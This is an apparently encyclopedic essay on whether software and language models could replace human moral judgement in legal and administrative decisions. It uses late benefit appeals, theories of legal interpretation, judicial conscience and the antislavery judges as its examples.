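# Whether automated systems can replace individual moral judgement in legal and social decisions

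## What would it mean for a machine to replace moral judgement?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether a defendant gets bail, a claimant gets a benefit, or a bank customer gets a loan. The people who used to make these decisions alone had to establish facts, apply rules, and sometimes judge what was fair. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades over whether software could take on that last task. In a 1977 article, the American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato asked whether computers could, or should, replace judges.

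The question became practical when judges began to use language models, AI systems that learn from text and can read a case file and write a reasoned decision. Avery (2026) recounts in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* how Lord Justice Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the paragraph into a judgment. Birss already knew the answer, and called the tool "jolly useful". Even earlier, in 2017, an interviewer asked John Roberts, the US Chief Justice, whether he could foresee smart machines assisting with fact-finding or even with judicial decisions, and he replied, "It's a day that's here."

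A moral judgement is a conclusion about what someone ought to do, or about what is fair or deserved. "It would be unfair to turn her away" is a moral judgement, whereas "she was in hospital" is a conclusion about fact and "her appeal was due on the 28th day" is one about what a rule requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes the reasoning behind such judgements as typically first-personal, meaning that people work out what they themselves morally ought to do and take responsibility for thinking it through well.

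Better information does not always settle a moral question. The encyclopedia's example is a medical researcher who could divert resources to treat the patient in front of her, but would slow research that would help future patients. She may know every relevant fact and still have to choose. Programming in the correct moral theory would not be enough either, because people test theories against their considered views of particular cases, and any theory rich enough to be plausible will contain conflicts of its own. The human judgement a machine would replace is also fallible. The same entry reports that people reason badly about morality, and that their answers shift with the order in which they hear the cases, even when they are professional philosophers.

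### A missed deadline

Suppose a benefits office turns down a woman's claim and she has 28 days to appeal. She is in hospital for most of that time, and her appeal arrives late. The law might allow no exceptions to the limit, or it might let the office accept a late appeal if she had "good cause".

A rule, such as a strict time limit, fixes the outcome in advance, while a standard, such as "good cause", leaves it to the decision-maker's judgement. The freedom a standard gives the decision-maker is called discretion. Real systems contain both rules and standards. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) used both before a new body replaced it in October 2024. According to the AAT's *Is there a time limit for applying?*, it had no power to extend a nine-day limit in certain visa cases, but could extend a 28-day limit in others if the applicant explained the delay in writing.

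US Social Security staff apply a good-cause standard to late appeals. Under the Social Security Administration's regulation *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review* (1980), they must consider what kept the person from appealing in time, whether the agency misled her, and whether illness or poor English stood in her way. The first example in the regulation is a serious illness that prevented her from making contact in person, in writing or through a friend or relative. A staff manual, the Social Security Administration's *Late Filed Requests for Administrative Review Under the Fee Petition Process* (1995), includes a case very like the one above, though it concerns a 30-day limit for disputing a representative's fee. A claimant who spent five weeks in hospital, saw the notice only when she came home, and sent in a hospital record had good cause. Another claimant, who said that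 a notice had taken a month to reach her, did not have good cause because the file showed that she had telephoned about it after a week.

Facts almost entirely settle those two examples. A harder case would be a claimant who spent ten of the 28 days in hospital, came home weak, and had a sister who could have posted the form. No record will show how much effort an office may fairly expect of the claimant. An official has to decide that, and the decision is a moral judgement even if the official never calls it one.

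Someone may first have to decide whether the strict version really is strict. In England, nurses and midwives had 28 days to appeal against disciplinary decisions, and courts had no express power to allow more. A High Court judge therefore said that he had "no option but to strike out" two late appeals. In *Victoria Adesina v Nursing and Midwifery Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal had to consider whether the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights softened the limit. English courts now accept such late appeals in exceptional circumstances, which are hard to show. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2023) quotes a ruling that illustrates this difficulty with examples, including a three-day delay by someone who could not find the money for the court fee.

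The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on late appeals. In 2007, in *Bowles v. Russell*, it barred a prisoner's late appeal although he had met the date that a federal judge had mistakenly given him. Four years later it considered the case of David Henderson, a Korean War veteran with paranoid schizophrenia. The ABA Journal's *Blown Deadline Doesn't Necessarily Bar Veteran's Appeal, Supreme Court Rules* reported that his lawyers blamed his illness for his late benefits appeal. This time the Court held unanimously that missing the 120-day deadline did not automatically remove a court's power to hear the case. SCOTUSblog's *Deadline for filing notice of appeal with the Veterans Court* explains that the justices relied partly on the special care Congress takes over veterans' claims, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether Henderson qualified for an exception.

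Other decisions mix fact, rule and moral judgement in different proportions. Jurors may have to decide whether a frightened man used reasonable force. A sentencing judge decides how much punishment an offender deserves, and a judge in a civil case may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care. Child protection workers weigh the danger to a child at home against the harm of taking the child away. Private lenders and employers make most credit and hiring decisions. These look more like predictions about whether someone will repay a loan or do a job well, but the lender or employer still has to choose which information it is fair to use.

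### Conscience and office

Individual moral reasoning is a person's own thinking about what is right, and that person is responsible for it. Professional legal ethics, by contrast, consists of the duties that come with being a lawyer or judge, such as impartiality, confidentiality and fidelity to law. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, an article in the legal magazine Advocate, lists what people ask of judges, including impartiality, setting aside personal sympathies and getting through the work in reasonable time, and likens the list to an algorithm. Conscience is harder to describe as an algorithm, and it sometimes conflicts with professional duties.

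In 2004 Paul Cassell, a federal judge in Utah, had to sentence Weldon Angelos, who had sold marijuana while carrying a gun. Angelos had no criminal record and had never brandished the weapon. Federal law set a sentence of five years for the first count of carrying a gun while dealing drugs and 25 for each further count, so his three counts came to 55 years, on top of any sentence for the drugs. In *U.S. v. Angelos* (2004), Cassell called that result "unjust, cruel, and even irrational" and noted that the government's own expert sentencing commission thought roughly two years appropriate for having the guns.

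Cassell thought the 55-year sentence was morally wrong, but he imposed it because his office required him to. Nilsen's *Indecent Standards* quotes his explanation that "in our system of separated powers Congress makes the final decisions" about criminal penalties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cruel, but Not That Unusual*, he then asked President Bush to shorten the sentence and Congress to change the law. Judges still face this conflict. In *United States of America v. Kaream Akton Moore*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described himself as "obliged" to send a man with a long history of substance abuse to prison for five years, which he did not think equitable.

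A pocket calculator could have worked out the 55-year sentence, but whether it could have replaced Cassell depends on which part of his work is in question.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of automated system follows rules that a programmer writes in advance. For the strict deadline, the program counts the days from the notice to the appeal and rejects any appeal over the limit. A programmer could try to handle good cause the same way by turning the official examples into a checklist, so that the program accepts a late appeal if a hospital record covers the whole period. But the American list is explicitly open-ended, and sooner or later a claimant will have a good reason that the checklist doesn't include.

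To build a statistical score, developers feed in past cases with known results, and an algorithm finds which features went with which results. The system then gives each new case a number. Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard used machine learning to predict court judgments as early as 1974, according to COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. The best-known score in criminal justice is COMPAS, an American product that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A score for late appeals might give a 70 per cent chance that an official would find good cause. That number predicts what officials would do and does not measure whether their decisions were fair. It becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a cut-off.

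Given the claimant's letter, her hospital record, the regulation and an instruction to decide, a language model will write a decision with reasons. It can address whether her sister could have posted the form, even though nobody wrote a rule about sisters. The argument about moral judgement has moved to language models because their output, unlike a date calculation or a percentage, has the form of a moral judgement.

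### From advice to final decision

How much a machine replaces also depends on how much people hand over to it. In the most modest role, it only advises. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, has asked language models about the ordinary meaning of disputed words and discussed doing so in two opinions. Even advice can cause unease. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper he used AI as an "adjunct" to his work. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

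Drafting goes further. Avery describes two German court systems, OLGA and Frauke, that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments in bulk. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, distinguishes between a machine that writes up a result the judge has already reached and one that proposes a result for the judge to accept or reject. In the second arrangement the judge still signs, but the first answer about what should happen comes from the software.

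Volokh would then let the machine decide. He argues that if judges regularly adopt its drafts, there is little reason to keep it as an assistant. He calls the change "the AI Promotion", after law firms' promotion of associates to partner. He suggests trying it in arbitration, a private alternative to the courts. A machine's decisions might be final or open to appeal to a person. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country in 2030 whose human legislators write the laws and whose state language model, "Judge.AI", applies them to the facts. Judge.AI also gives citizens advisory opinions beforehand. Kieffaber defends the idea, and thinks anyone who believes judges should simply apply a statute's text is bound to welcome it.

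A minor administrative decision can be final. Under the Social Security Administration's *Good Cause for Extending the Time Limit to File an Appeal* (2023), a technician who does not find good cause for a late request for reconsideration dismisses it and sends a notice without the usual paragraph on appeal rights. The technician must also check that the earlier decision was correct and consider whether to reopen it. Even so, software that made only the good-cause finding would have more power over someone who filed late because of a hospital stay than software that drafted opinions for a supreme court.

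### Three meanings of "replace"

People who ask whether a machine can replace moral judgement may be asking whether it can reach the same outcomes as a good human decision-maker, do the same kind of reasoning, or hold the same authority.

Volokh holds that we should judge a system by its output, not its method. In his proposed test, a program competes against, say, ten average performers on ten tasks, and expert evaluators grade the results without knowing which are the machine's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average. For judicial opinions, the evaluators judge whether the machine's are as persuasive as those of human judges. This was a thought experiment when Volokh wrote, because no program could draft a serious opinion, but now anyone could run it. The test's weak point is the grading. In the case of the sister and the unposted form, the evaluators have no set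 answer to grade against, so they have to use their own moral judgement to say which opinion is better. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* acknowledges that some commentators think law too indeterminate for anyone to show that a machine is more accurate than a judge, and sets out three ways it might still be shown, by consensus, by comparison and by process.

One can grant everything Volokh wants and still object to how a machine reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, supposes that an AI system could accurately predict what a good judge would decide. He argues that the prediction would still rest on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, not on the sort of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, expects machines to overtake people at describing the law, predicting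 rulings and framing persuasive arguments. He sees a lasting role for people only if three claims hold: that legal practice requires moral judgement, that moral judgement requires a first-person perspective (the standpoint of a subject who experiences and chooses), and that a machine cannot have one. Philosophers contest all three, and Davis offers only the beginnings of an argument for them. If the claims are true, no machine reasons morally about the woman in hospital, but it doesn't follow that a machine would treat her appeal any worse than an official would.

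Avery raises the separate question of whether law made by a machine would have the same authority as law made by people, even if the machine copied human legal reasoning perfectly. He observes that in mathematics most of us are content with correct answers, whatever we think is going on inside the computer. Law may be different. People treat an opinion as law if a judge signs it, but it is not obvious that they should treat the same words the same way if no judge has signed them. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions. A legislature or a constitutional amendment can supply that kind of formal power, but legitimacy, which gives a decision-maker the right to decide, may require more.

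A language model might agree with experienced officials about good cause as often as they agree with one another, which would give its defenders a strong case on outcomes. But that agreement would not show that the model weighs the claimant's reasons as a person does, or that she has any duty to accept its answer. With a strict deadline, a program that counts days will match a careful official every time, and counting involves no moral reasoning for it to reproduce. The remaining questions are whether the program has the right to turn her away and whether a limit with no exceptions was fair, which the legislature settled before she fell ill.

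## Does deciding a legal case require moral judgement?

For more than fifty years, legal philosophers have argued about whether anyone can say what the law is without first deciding what it ought to be. Legal positivists believe this is possible because they think the content of the law ultimately depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted. Their opponents, often called natural lawyers, hold that finding out what the law is at least sometimes requires moral judgement.

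Davis argues that a computer that cannot reason morally can play only a limited part in interpreting the law if the natural lawyers are right, but may be able to interpret it well enough if the positivists are right. However, judges also do other work, and the leading positivists accept that this sometimes involves making moral judgements.

### Vehicles in the park

H.L.A. Hart, the most influential legal positivist, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that general words need a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them, but also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge cannot deduce the answer to these cases from the rule, so someone has to take responsibility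 for deciding whether the word applies. A sensible decision depends on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve.

Under the "good cause" standard, if the woman spent all 28 days in hospital, unable to contact anyone, her case is in the core, and a program could accept her appeal from the hospital record alone. The harder version, in which she spent ten days in hospital and had a helpful sister, is in the penumbra. Even the strict limit has a penumbra. If she handed the form to a nurse on day 27 and the nurse posted it on day 29, whether she appealed in time depends on what "appealed" means.

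Hart did not think that a decision in the penumbra has to be a moral one. People also use "ought" with standards other than moral ones, as when a failed poisoner says, "I ought to have given her a second dose." Sentencing seems the plainest example of moral judgement, because the judge weighs the protection of society against the misery of punishment and the chance of reform. But a Nazi court could choose a critic's sentence by asking what would best terrorise the public, and Hart thought such a decision could be intelligent and purposeful without a moral aim.

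A benefits official could similarly interpret "good cause" by considering only the budget. Davis replies that a computer unable to assess good aims may have just as much trouble with evil ones. This reply is weaker in the budget case, since software can minimise spending. But an office that applied the standard this way would defeat the standard's purpose, which is to be fair to claimants.

Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in the same law review, doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. He imagined people wanting to put a military truck "in perfect working order" in a park that bans vehicles, as a war memorial. In ordinary speech, a truck is certainly a vehicle. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the example to argue that a rule's language can never settle a case by itself, and that one also has to ask what the rule is for. Fuller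 thought Hart treated interpretation largely as a search for the meaning of single words.

The truck example shows that a case can look plain and turn out not to be. It is weaker evidence that every case requires an inquiry into the rule's purpose, since a park keeper can stop a family driving across the grass without asking what the rule is for. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart replied to critics of this kind that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." In his view, most laws apply quite clearly, and this is why people find them easy to follow.

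### Dworkin's chain novel

Ronald Dworkin thought that the content of law sometimes depends on the answer to a moral question. In *Natural Law Revisited* (1982), he admits to being "guilty of natural law" if the term means holding this view. He also rejected the idea that judges have to make new law in hard cases because existing law doesn't settle them.

Ronald Dworkin compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. A writer who inherits the opening of *A Christmas Carol* may have to decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or corrupted by capitalism. If the existing text rules out one reading, the writer has to use the other. If both fit, the writer should pick the one that makes the better novel. A judge does the same with past decisions, but uses political and moral standards instead of literary ones. The judge's interpretation has to fit the record and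 justify it by showing it in its best light.

One of Dworkin's examples is whether a careless driver who injures someone should pay for the distress of a relative who saw it happen. Past decisions might fit both a principle that drivers pay for any harm they could foresee and one that limits payment to people in physical danger. A judge who finds both acceptable should choose the one that better respects the rights of injured people. But the principle must still fit past decisions, so a judge who believes in strong consumers' rights may have to concede that the law has rejected them if a long unbroken line of decisions favours manufacturers. Constitutional cases have the same structure. The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* describes how Dworkin would approach a ban on physician-assisted suicide, by asking which principle makes best sense of earlier rulings that protected intensely private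 choices.

Suppose that officials deciding late appeals have always excused people who were in hospital and never excused people who forgot. Two principles fit this record. The first excuses only people who could not have appealed in time, and the second excuses anyone who did as much as an office could fairly expect. The claimant with the sister loses under the first and may win under the second. Dworkin's judge has to decide which principle is morally better, and will then say that the claimant had a legal right to that result all along. Hart would say that the official made a choice the law had left open. They describe the decision differently, but on either account the standard alone does not determine it. If the time limit were strict and officials had never made an exception, she would probably lose, because excusing her would not fit the record.

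Davis regards fit as descriptive and expects that computers may become better than people at assessing it, which makes it appealing to leave fit to a machine and justification to a person. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) likens precedent to a language model's training data. Judges and models both extend patterns from the past, and both need something more when those patterns could be extended in several ways.

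However, the tests of fit and justification cannot be cleanly separated, and Davis calls them "nested". Before interpreting a statute, a judge has to decide how much weight to give its text, its legislative history and the justice of the outcome, and that decision involves both fit and justification. Dworkin adds that how well a principle must fit past decisions depends partly on its moral appeal, so a far better principle may receive "the benefit of a less stringent test of fit". Anyone who writes a program to rank principles by how many past decisions they explain is therefore taking a moral position on how far a good principle may depart from those decisions.

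Dworkin later went further and treated law as a part of political morality rather than a separate system. *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs* discusses the chapter in which he makes this change. On that view, a computer that cannot reason morally could not master law as a separate field, though it could still help find and compare legal materials.

### Positivists on moral standards

Some positivists, known as inclusive positivists, think a society can write moral tests into its law. They hold that social facts determine the law but may themselves require moral judgement. Davis counts Hart among them. The standard example is the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment. Under American law, applying the ban may depend on which practices people accepted when they adopted it, which a historian could determine, or on whether a punishment really is cruel. A machine without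 moral judgement could apply the ban under the historical reading but not the moral one.

"Good cause" works the same way. If officials and courts treated the published examples as the whole test, an official would only have to check the claimant's story against them. Since the American list of examples is open-ended, an inclusive positivist can say that fairness to the claimant is part of the legal test itself.

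Exclusive positivists deny that morality is ever part of the law. Joseph Raz argues that when people disagree about what is fair, the purpose of an authority is to settle the matter. If an official had to reopen the debate about fair time limits to find out what the limit was, the legislature would have settled nothing. Scott Shapiro compares law to a plan, which lets people get on with their lives without arguing over every moral question again.

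Raz separates the law of the land from the standards that courts have to apply. On his theory, a computer could find out what the legislature did and report the law without any moral reasoning, but deciding a case may require more. For example, British rules sometimes direct a British court to apply Polish law. The judge then has to get Polish law right, but it does not become part of British law. Raz thinks that judges use morality in the same way, without making it part of the law.

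Shapiro, too, accepts that a judge may need moral judgement to apply words such as "unreasonable" or "unconscionable" (lawyers' term for grossly unfair contracts). He gives English grammar as another example of something judges must use although it is not law. He also accepts that judges sometimes make new law when the plan does not cover a situation, and that they may rely on morality to do it.

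Raz himself saw a difficulty in treating morality like foreign law. Polish law has no force in a British court until British law directs the judge to it, whereas morality applies to people anyway. He concludes that laws that seem to incorporate morality actually keep the law from excluding it. On this account, a strict limit excludes the claimant's illness from consideration, and the words "good cause" prevent this. The official deciding the ten-day case still has to decide how much effort it was fair to expect. An exclusive positivist would insist only that her answer does not state what the law already was.

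Davis is therefore right that all the main schools give moral judgement some role in a judge's work. Their agreement doesn't establish how large that role is, and Hart is still right that judges can pursue non-moral aims.

The American realists of the 1930s were more interested in what judges did than in what they ought to do. Karl Llewellyn wrote that "what these officials do about disputes" is the law, although Hart records that he later called these "unhappy words". If Llewellyn's original claim were right, a score giving a claimant a 70 per cent chance of success would nearly be a statement of the law. Such a score might help the claimant's lawyer, but an official cannot decide an appeal by predicting her own decision. Davis (2018) makes a similar distinction in *Law Without Mind*. He thinks positivism suits people who want to describe the law or predict rulings, while people who look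 to the law for moral guidance have to use moral judgement to interpret it.

### Equity

Hart's hard cases arise because the words of a rule are unclear, but Aristotle worried about rules that are clear and still give a bad result. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he explains that laws have to be general, and that on some matters no general statement will be right every time. When a case arises that the lawmaker did not foresee, equity corrects the rule to match what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

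A claimant who lies unconscious for all 28 days of a strict limit is a case of this kind. The English judges in *Adesina* imagined a similar case, in which a nurse goes into intensive care as soon as she receives the decision against her and remains in "blameless ignorance" that her time is running out. The two real nurses had conceded in the lower court that the limit was absolute, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2013) explains. The Court of Appeal still made an exception, relying on human rights law rather than on Aristotle. It drew on an extradition case in which, by its account, Lord Mance had weighed finality and certainty against access to justice.

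According to the law report summary *Adesina v Nursing and Midwifery Council; Baines v Same* (2013), an appellant needs exceptional circumstances and must also be someone who "personally had done all she could" to appeal in time. That is easy to say of an unconscious woman, but applying the test to the woman with the sister raises the moral question again. Judges also disagree about such cases. Counsel's *Daniels v Nursing and Midwifery Council* summarises the case of the three-day delay over a court fee, in which a High Court judge gave the nurse extra time and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Another example quoted by 2 Hare Court is a person without a lawyer who tried to file by email on the last day, when the rules required another method, and ended up almost a week late.

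Equity may need no moral judgement where parliamentary debates contain a clue to what the lawmaker would have wanted. That is a question of fact, and a computer that had read every debate might answer it better than a judge. But if nobody in the legislature ever thought about unconscious claimants, there is no intention to discover, and the judge has to make a moral judgement about what a fair-minded legislature would have wanted.

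### Making the moral choice once

Equity lets officials correct a rule in deserving cases, but they can also use that power to favour friends, and nobody can be sure in advance what they will do. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, wanted the legislature to make the moral choices instead. It would enact a complete code, the Pannomion, designed to produce the most welfare, and judges would apply it. Ferraro (2010), in *Direct and indirect utilitarianism in Bentham's theory of adjudication*, quotes his objection to judges who follow their own view of the people's welfare: "this is not judicature, but sovereignty". Bentham also thought that people plan around the law and suffer when a court upsets their expectations.

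Bentham's judges would still have had to notice bad results. A judge who thought the code would do harm in a particular case had to announce the decision it required, suspend that decision, and propose an amendment to the legislature, which had the last word. Ferraro reads Bentham as wanting to punish judges who neglected this duty. Gerald Postema, a philosopher of law, has argued that the judges could also set the code aside on their own authority, but Ferraro finds little support for that in the texts. Under either reading, a judge has to see that turning away the unconscious claimant would be harmful. A program that only counts days would never refer her case to anyone, because it does not assess harm.

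Bentham gave judges more freedom over procedure and evidence because he thought the circumstances too varied for general rules. In one of his examples, a man owes a five-shilling penalty for dumping a barrow-load of rubbish beside a road, and the only witness has gone to the East Indies. Nobody would force the witness to come back over such a small penalty. A time limit for appeals is arguably procedure too, so even Bentham, who hated judge-made law, might have let an official consider the claimant's illness.

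Prussia attempted a comprehensive code in the late eighteenth century and told its courts to give no weight to earlier decisions. A royal commission then had to issue volumes of supplementary rules, and precedent influenced the courts anyway. The state eventually dissolved the commission and let judges interpret the code. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the main drafters of the French Civil Code, was less ambitious. Double Aspect's *Portalis versus Bentham (Part I)* (2015) describes his view that trying to foresee everything is a "dangerous temptation". He expected experience to fill the gaps in the code one by one, and thought judges would have to fill most of them.

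These failures are a stronger argument against complete codes than against clear rules. With a clear rule, the claimant knows what she has to do, two offices will treat her alike, and an official who dislikes her has little power to treat her worse. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so they make most sense for situations that come up often. Benefit appeals are one such situation. But a strict rule rejects the unconscious claimant and accepts someone who idly put off the form until day 27. A legislature may reasonably accept these results, but deciding whether to accept them is a moral judgement. It can also decide badly, as Weldon Angelos's 55-year sentence shows.

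Under formalism, judges should decide cases by legal rules alone and respect what the legislature chose. Hart argued that judges cannot do this by logic, because logic doesn't determine what a word covers. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park, and a judge defines a vehicle by the features of a typical one: it runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The rule would then ban electric toy cars and allow bicycles, whether or not that makes sense for a park. A programmer who turns examples of "good cause" into a checklist risks the same mistake.

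Formalists have a stronger argument when they say that it is fair to apply a law's plain meaning. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines, because the statute used the word "vehicle", which would not make most people think of a plane. Hart accepts that a judge may read a criminal statute in its everyday sense because it is fairer to do so. But the reason for reading the words narrowly is then fairness, and a judge still has to decide when it outweighs the purpose of the law.

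Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a new kind of codification, in which a language model translates statutes into a formal programming language and a separate program checks the result. In one example, the program calculates German deadlines. It starts counting the day after the event, treats one month from 31 January as the last day of February, and moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday to the next working day. For calculations like these, they say, the checker can guarantee that the answer follows from the rule as coded, but not that the code matches the law. For a less precise test, such as whether an activity is "economic in nature", it can confirm only that an argument covers every required step and that the steps follow logically. Whether the activity meets the test depends on "a judgment that no formal system can supply".

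Heydari and Leowald expect courts to have less room for judgement as precedents accumulate. Suppose a court bans mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, even though people ride them for fun. That precedent settles a later case about a motor scooter with the same features. It doesn't settle a case about an ambulance, because no court has yet weighed emergency use as a reason. Hart would add that people keep inventing new things, so there will always be cases that precedents don't settle. Precedents can also mislead courts. In one case that Heydari and Leowald mention, a US appeals court thought an earlier decision had settled that a dredge was not a "vessel", and the Supreme Court then held that it was.

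Their formal language can at least flag cases the rules don't settle, giving one error if two exceptions conflict and another if no rule applies. Neither error would appear for the unconscious claimant under a strict time limit, because the program can work out from the rule and the date that she is late.

### Routine cases

Bentham's argument gets stronger as the share of routine cases rises. Hart believed that legal life consists "to a very large extent" of following determinate rules that need no fresh judgement each time. Heydari and Leowald, who quote him, say that this is where "most legal reasoning actually occurs". They give no count, and the number would vary by institution. In an office with a strict deadline, most appeals are plainly on time or plainly late. Appeal courts get a much higher share of doubtful cases, because people seldom pay lawyers to argue a point with only one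 possible answer. Hart called the penumbra "the daily diet of the law schools" and warned against becoming preoccupied with it. Anyone who knows the law mainly through famous cases will overestimate how often judges face a moral choice.

Routine cases still matter a great deal to the people in them, and people get them wrong. Heydari and Leowald cite a newsletter for Oregon lawyers which reports that missed deadlines account for 28 per cent of malpractice claims. An official has to establish when the notice arrived and whether a phone call shows that the claimant knew about it, and then match those facts to the words of the rule. As Hart observed, facts do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded". This work mostly takes care and honesty, and software may do some of it better than the official does.

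A person can therefore decide many cases correctly without making any moral judgement of her own, provided that whoever wrote the rule made a defensible one and that someone recognises the cases the rule does not suit. If the office sorts appeals only by date, a late letter from intensive care will end up in the same pile as letters from people who forgot. The office could have the program refer any late appeal that mentions a hospital to a member of staff. That would catch the unconscious claimant's appeal, but not one from a man who missed the deadline because he was looking for his missing daughter. Picking out his letter takes some sense of which misfortunes should excuse a missed deadline.

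## What does personal conscience add to the duties of an office?

Most lawyers would say that Paul Cassell did his job properly when he gave Weldon Angelos a 55-year sentence that he thought unjust. Professional legal ethics rests on the idea that officeholders should set aside some of their own moral views at work. If this were all that mattered, a machine without a conscience would have an advantage as a judge, since it would have nothing to set aside.

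### Fidelity to law

The philosophers who began the modern study of legal ethics in the 1970s worried more about lawyers than about judges. Luban, in *Misplaced Fidelity*, describes the "standard conception" they questioned, in which a lawyer must pursue the client's lawful aims by any lawful means, must not judge those aims morally, and bears no moral responsibility for helping. These philosophers asked how a professional role could permit, or even require, something that would be wrong for anyone else.

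The American law professor Bradley Wendel answers that people need law because they disagree about morality. Simon (2012) sets out the argument in *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, a critical review of Wendel's book *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law*. People who expect to keep disagreeing about what is just can still agree on a procedure and accept its result. Wendel compares this to two parties who sign a contract to go to arbitration. A loser who ignores the award because it was wrong has missed the point of having an arbitrator. Wendel borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that a valid law replaces a person's own reasons for acting, rather than adding one more to weigh against them. He accepts that legal entitlements will therefore be "relatively insensitive to justice or injustice in particular cases".

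He also argues that people obey burdensome laws partly because they expect others to obey them too. If each lawyer followed her own idea of justice, what she saw as principled disobedience would look to her neighbours like ordinary lawbreaking, and they would become less willing to comply themselves.

Legal work still requires judgement. Wendel, in *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*, says that lawyers are experts in applying legal norms, which may refer to moral principles but remain distinct from morality. On this view, an official deciding whether a claimant had "good cause" for a late appeal should ask what the standard means in law, rather than what she would forgive in a friend. Wendel treats the authority of law as a very strong presumption but allows exceptions. He accepts that lawyers could rightly assist the open civil disobedience of the civil rights movement, and he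 excludes thoroughly unjust states such as Nazi Germany.

David Luban would replace the standard conception with "moral activism", in which lawyers act as they would if they could not use the legal system as an excuse. William Simon criticises that conception differently. He thinks lawyers should be faithful to law, but that law contains both rules and principles, which lawyers have to weigh. He imagines an American county in the 1970s where a prosecutor uses a forgotten law against sex outside marriage to charge pregnant women, all of them poor and none white. One woman can win only if she and the father lie about which state they were in. Rules forbid perjury and forbid lawyers from assisting it. Simon argues the principles of privacy, fairness and equal treatment might outweigh those rules, so that presenting the lie could be the course most faithful to law.

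Few lawyers would go that far, but Simon has a real example to support him. When New York still required proof of fault for a divorce, lawyers presented perjured evidence for couples who agreed to divorce. Wendel condemns the practice. Simon replies that richer couples could get divorced in another state anyway, and that nobody has shown that the lies made New Yorkers less law-abiding in other matters. He makes the same point about drivers, most of whom break the speed limit a little without committing other crimes. Wendel's prediction of disorder is an empirical claim, and he offers no evidence for it. Simon admits that he could be wrong too, though he says his own view depends less on such predictions.

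Simon also distinguishes the person who writes the rules from the person who must act under them. A regulator may need a flat prohibition because it cannot trust lawyers in general, but that doesn't mean a particular lawyer should distrust her own judgement in every situation. People who design software to decide every late appeal in a country are in the regulator's position, because any exception they allow will apply to everybody.

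### The antislavery judges

In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover studied American judges who hated slavery but still sent people back to it. The Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850 provided for the return of people who had escaped to the free states. Levinson and Graber (2022), in *Justice Accused at 45*, note that under the 1850 Act the commissioners who heard these claims received ten dollars if they accepted the slave-catcher's word about the person's identity and five if they did not.

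Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice from Massachusetts, wrote in 1822 that the international slave trade violated "all the maxims of justice, mercy and humanity". Twenty years later he wrote the Court's opinion in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, which upheld the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793. He told a friend that he had always opposed slavery, "but I take my standard of duty as a judge from the Constitution." The southern states would not have joined the Union without a clause on fugitive slaves, and he had sworn to uphold the bargain. His colleague John McLean told an Ohio jury that almost everyone who had examined slavery admitted it was "founded in wrong". McLean still enforced the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, explaining in 1853 that the laws of nature were a matter for the people and their representatives, whereas judges look "to the law and to the law only".

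Cover called this conflict the "moral-formal dilemma". Genovese writes in *The Political Foundations of Justice* that Cover thought a simplistic model of law left a judge with four choices: enforcing a law he believed wrong, disregarding it for conscience's sake, resigning, or cheating. A benefits official has the same four choices when a letter from a patient in intensive care arrives after a strict deadline, and could cheat by stamping it with an earlier date. Cover believed that judges had more options than this because they help determine what the law will become.

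*The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* (2011) goes further and argues that the judges were not trapped. Lawyers at the time had serious arguments that the 1850 Act was unconstitutional. It gave the alleged fugitive no jury, it handed the decision to commissioners who lacked the protections of a federal judge, and its fees gave them a financial interest in the result. Neutral legal principles would have supported a ruling either way. The article argues that prominent judges upheld the Act because they believed the Union would otherwise break up. One of them, Justice Samuel Nelson, told a grand jury that the Union depended on northerners honouring the duty to return fugitives.

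Genovese, a historian of slavery, thinks better of the judges for that motive. In his view they were refusing to start a war the North was not ready for. But if they upheld the Act to prevent a war, they were making a moral judgement about what mattered most, while telling everyone, and perhaps themselves, that the law had left them no choice. Cover wrote that the ideal judge in the positivist tradition was "will-less", and Genovese remarks that every slaveholder wanted the same of a slave. Software comes closer to that ideal than Story or McLean could, and its operators could even more easily say that nobody had made a choice.

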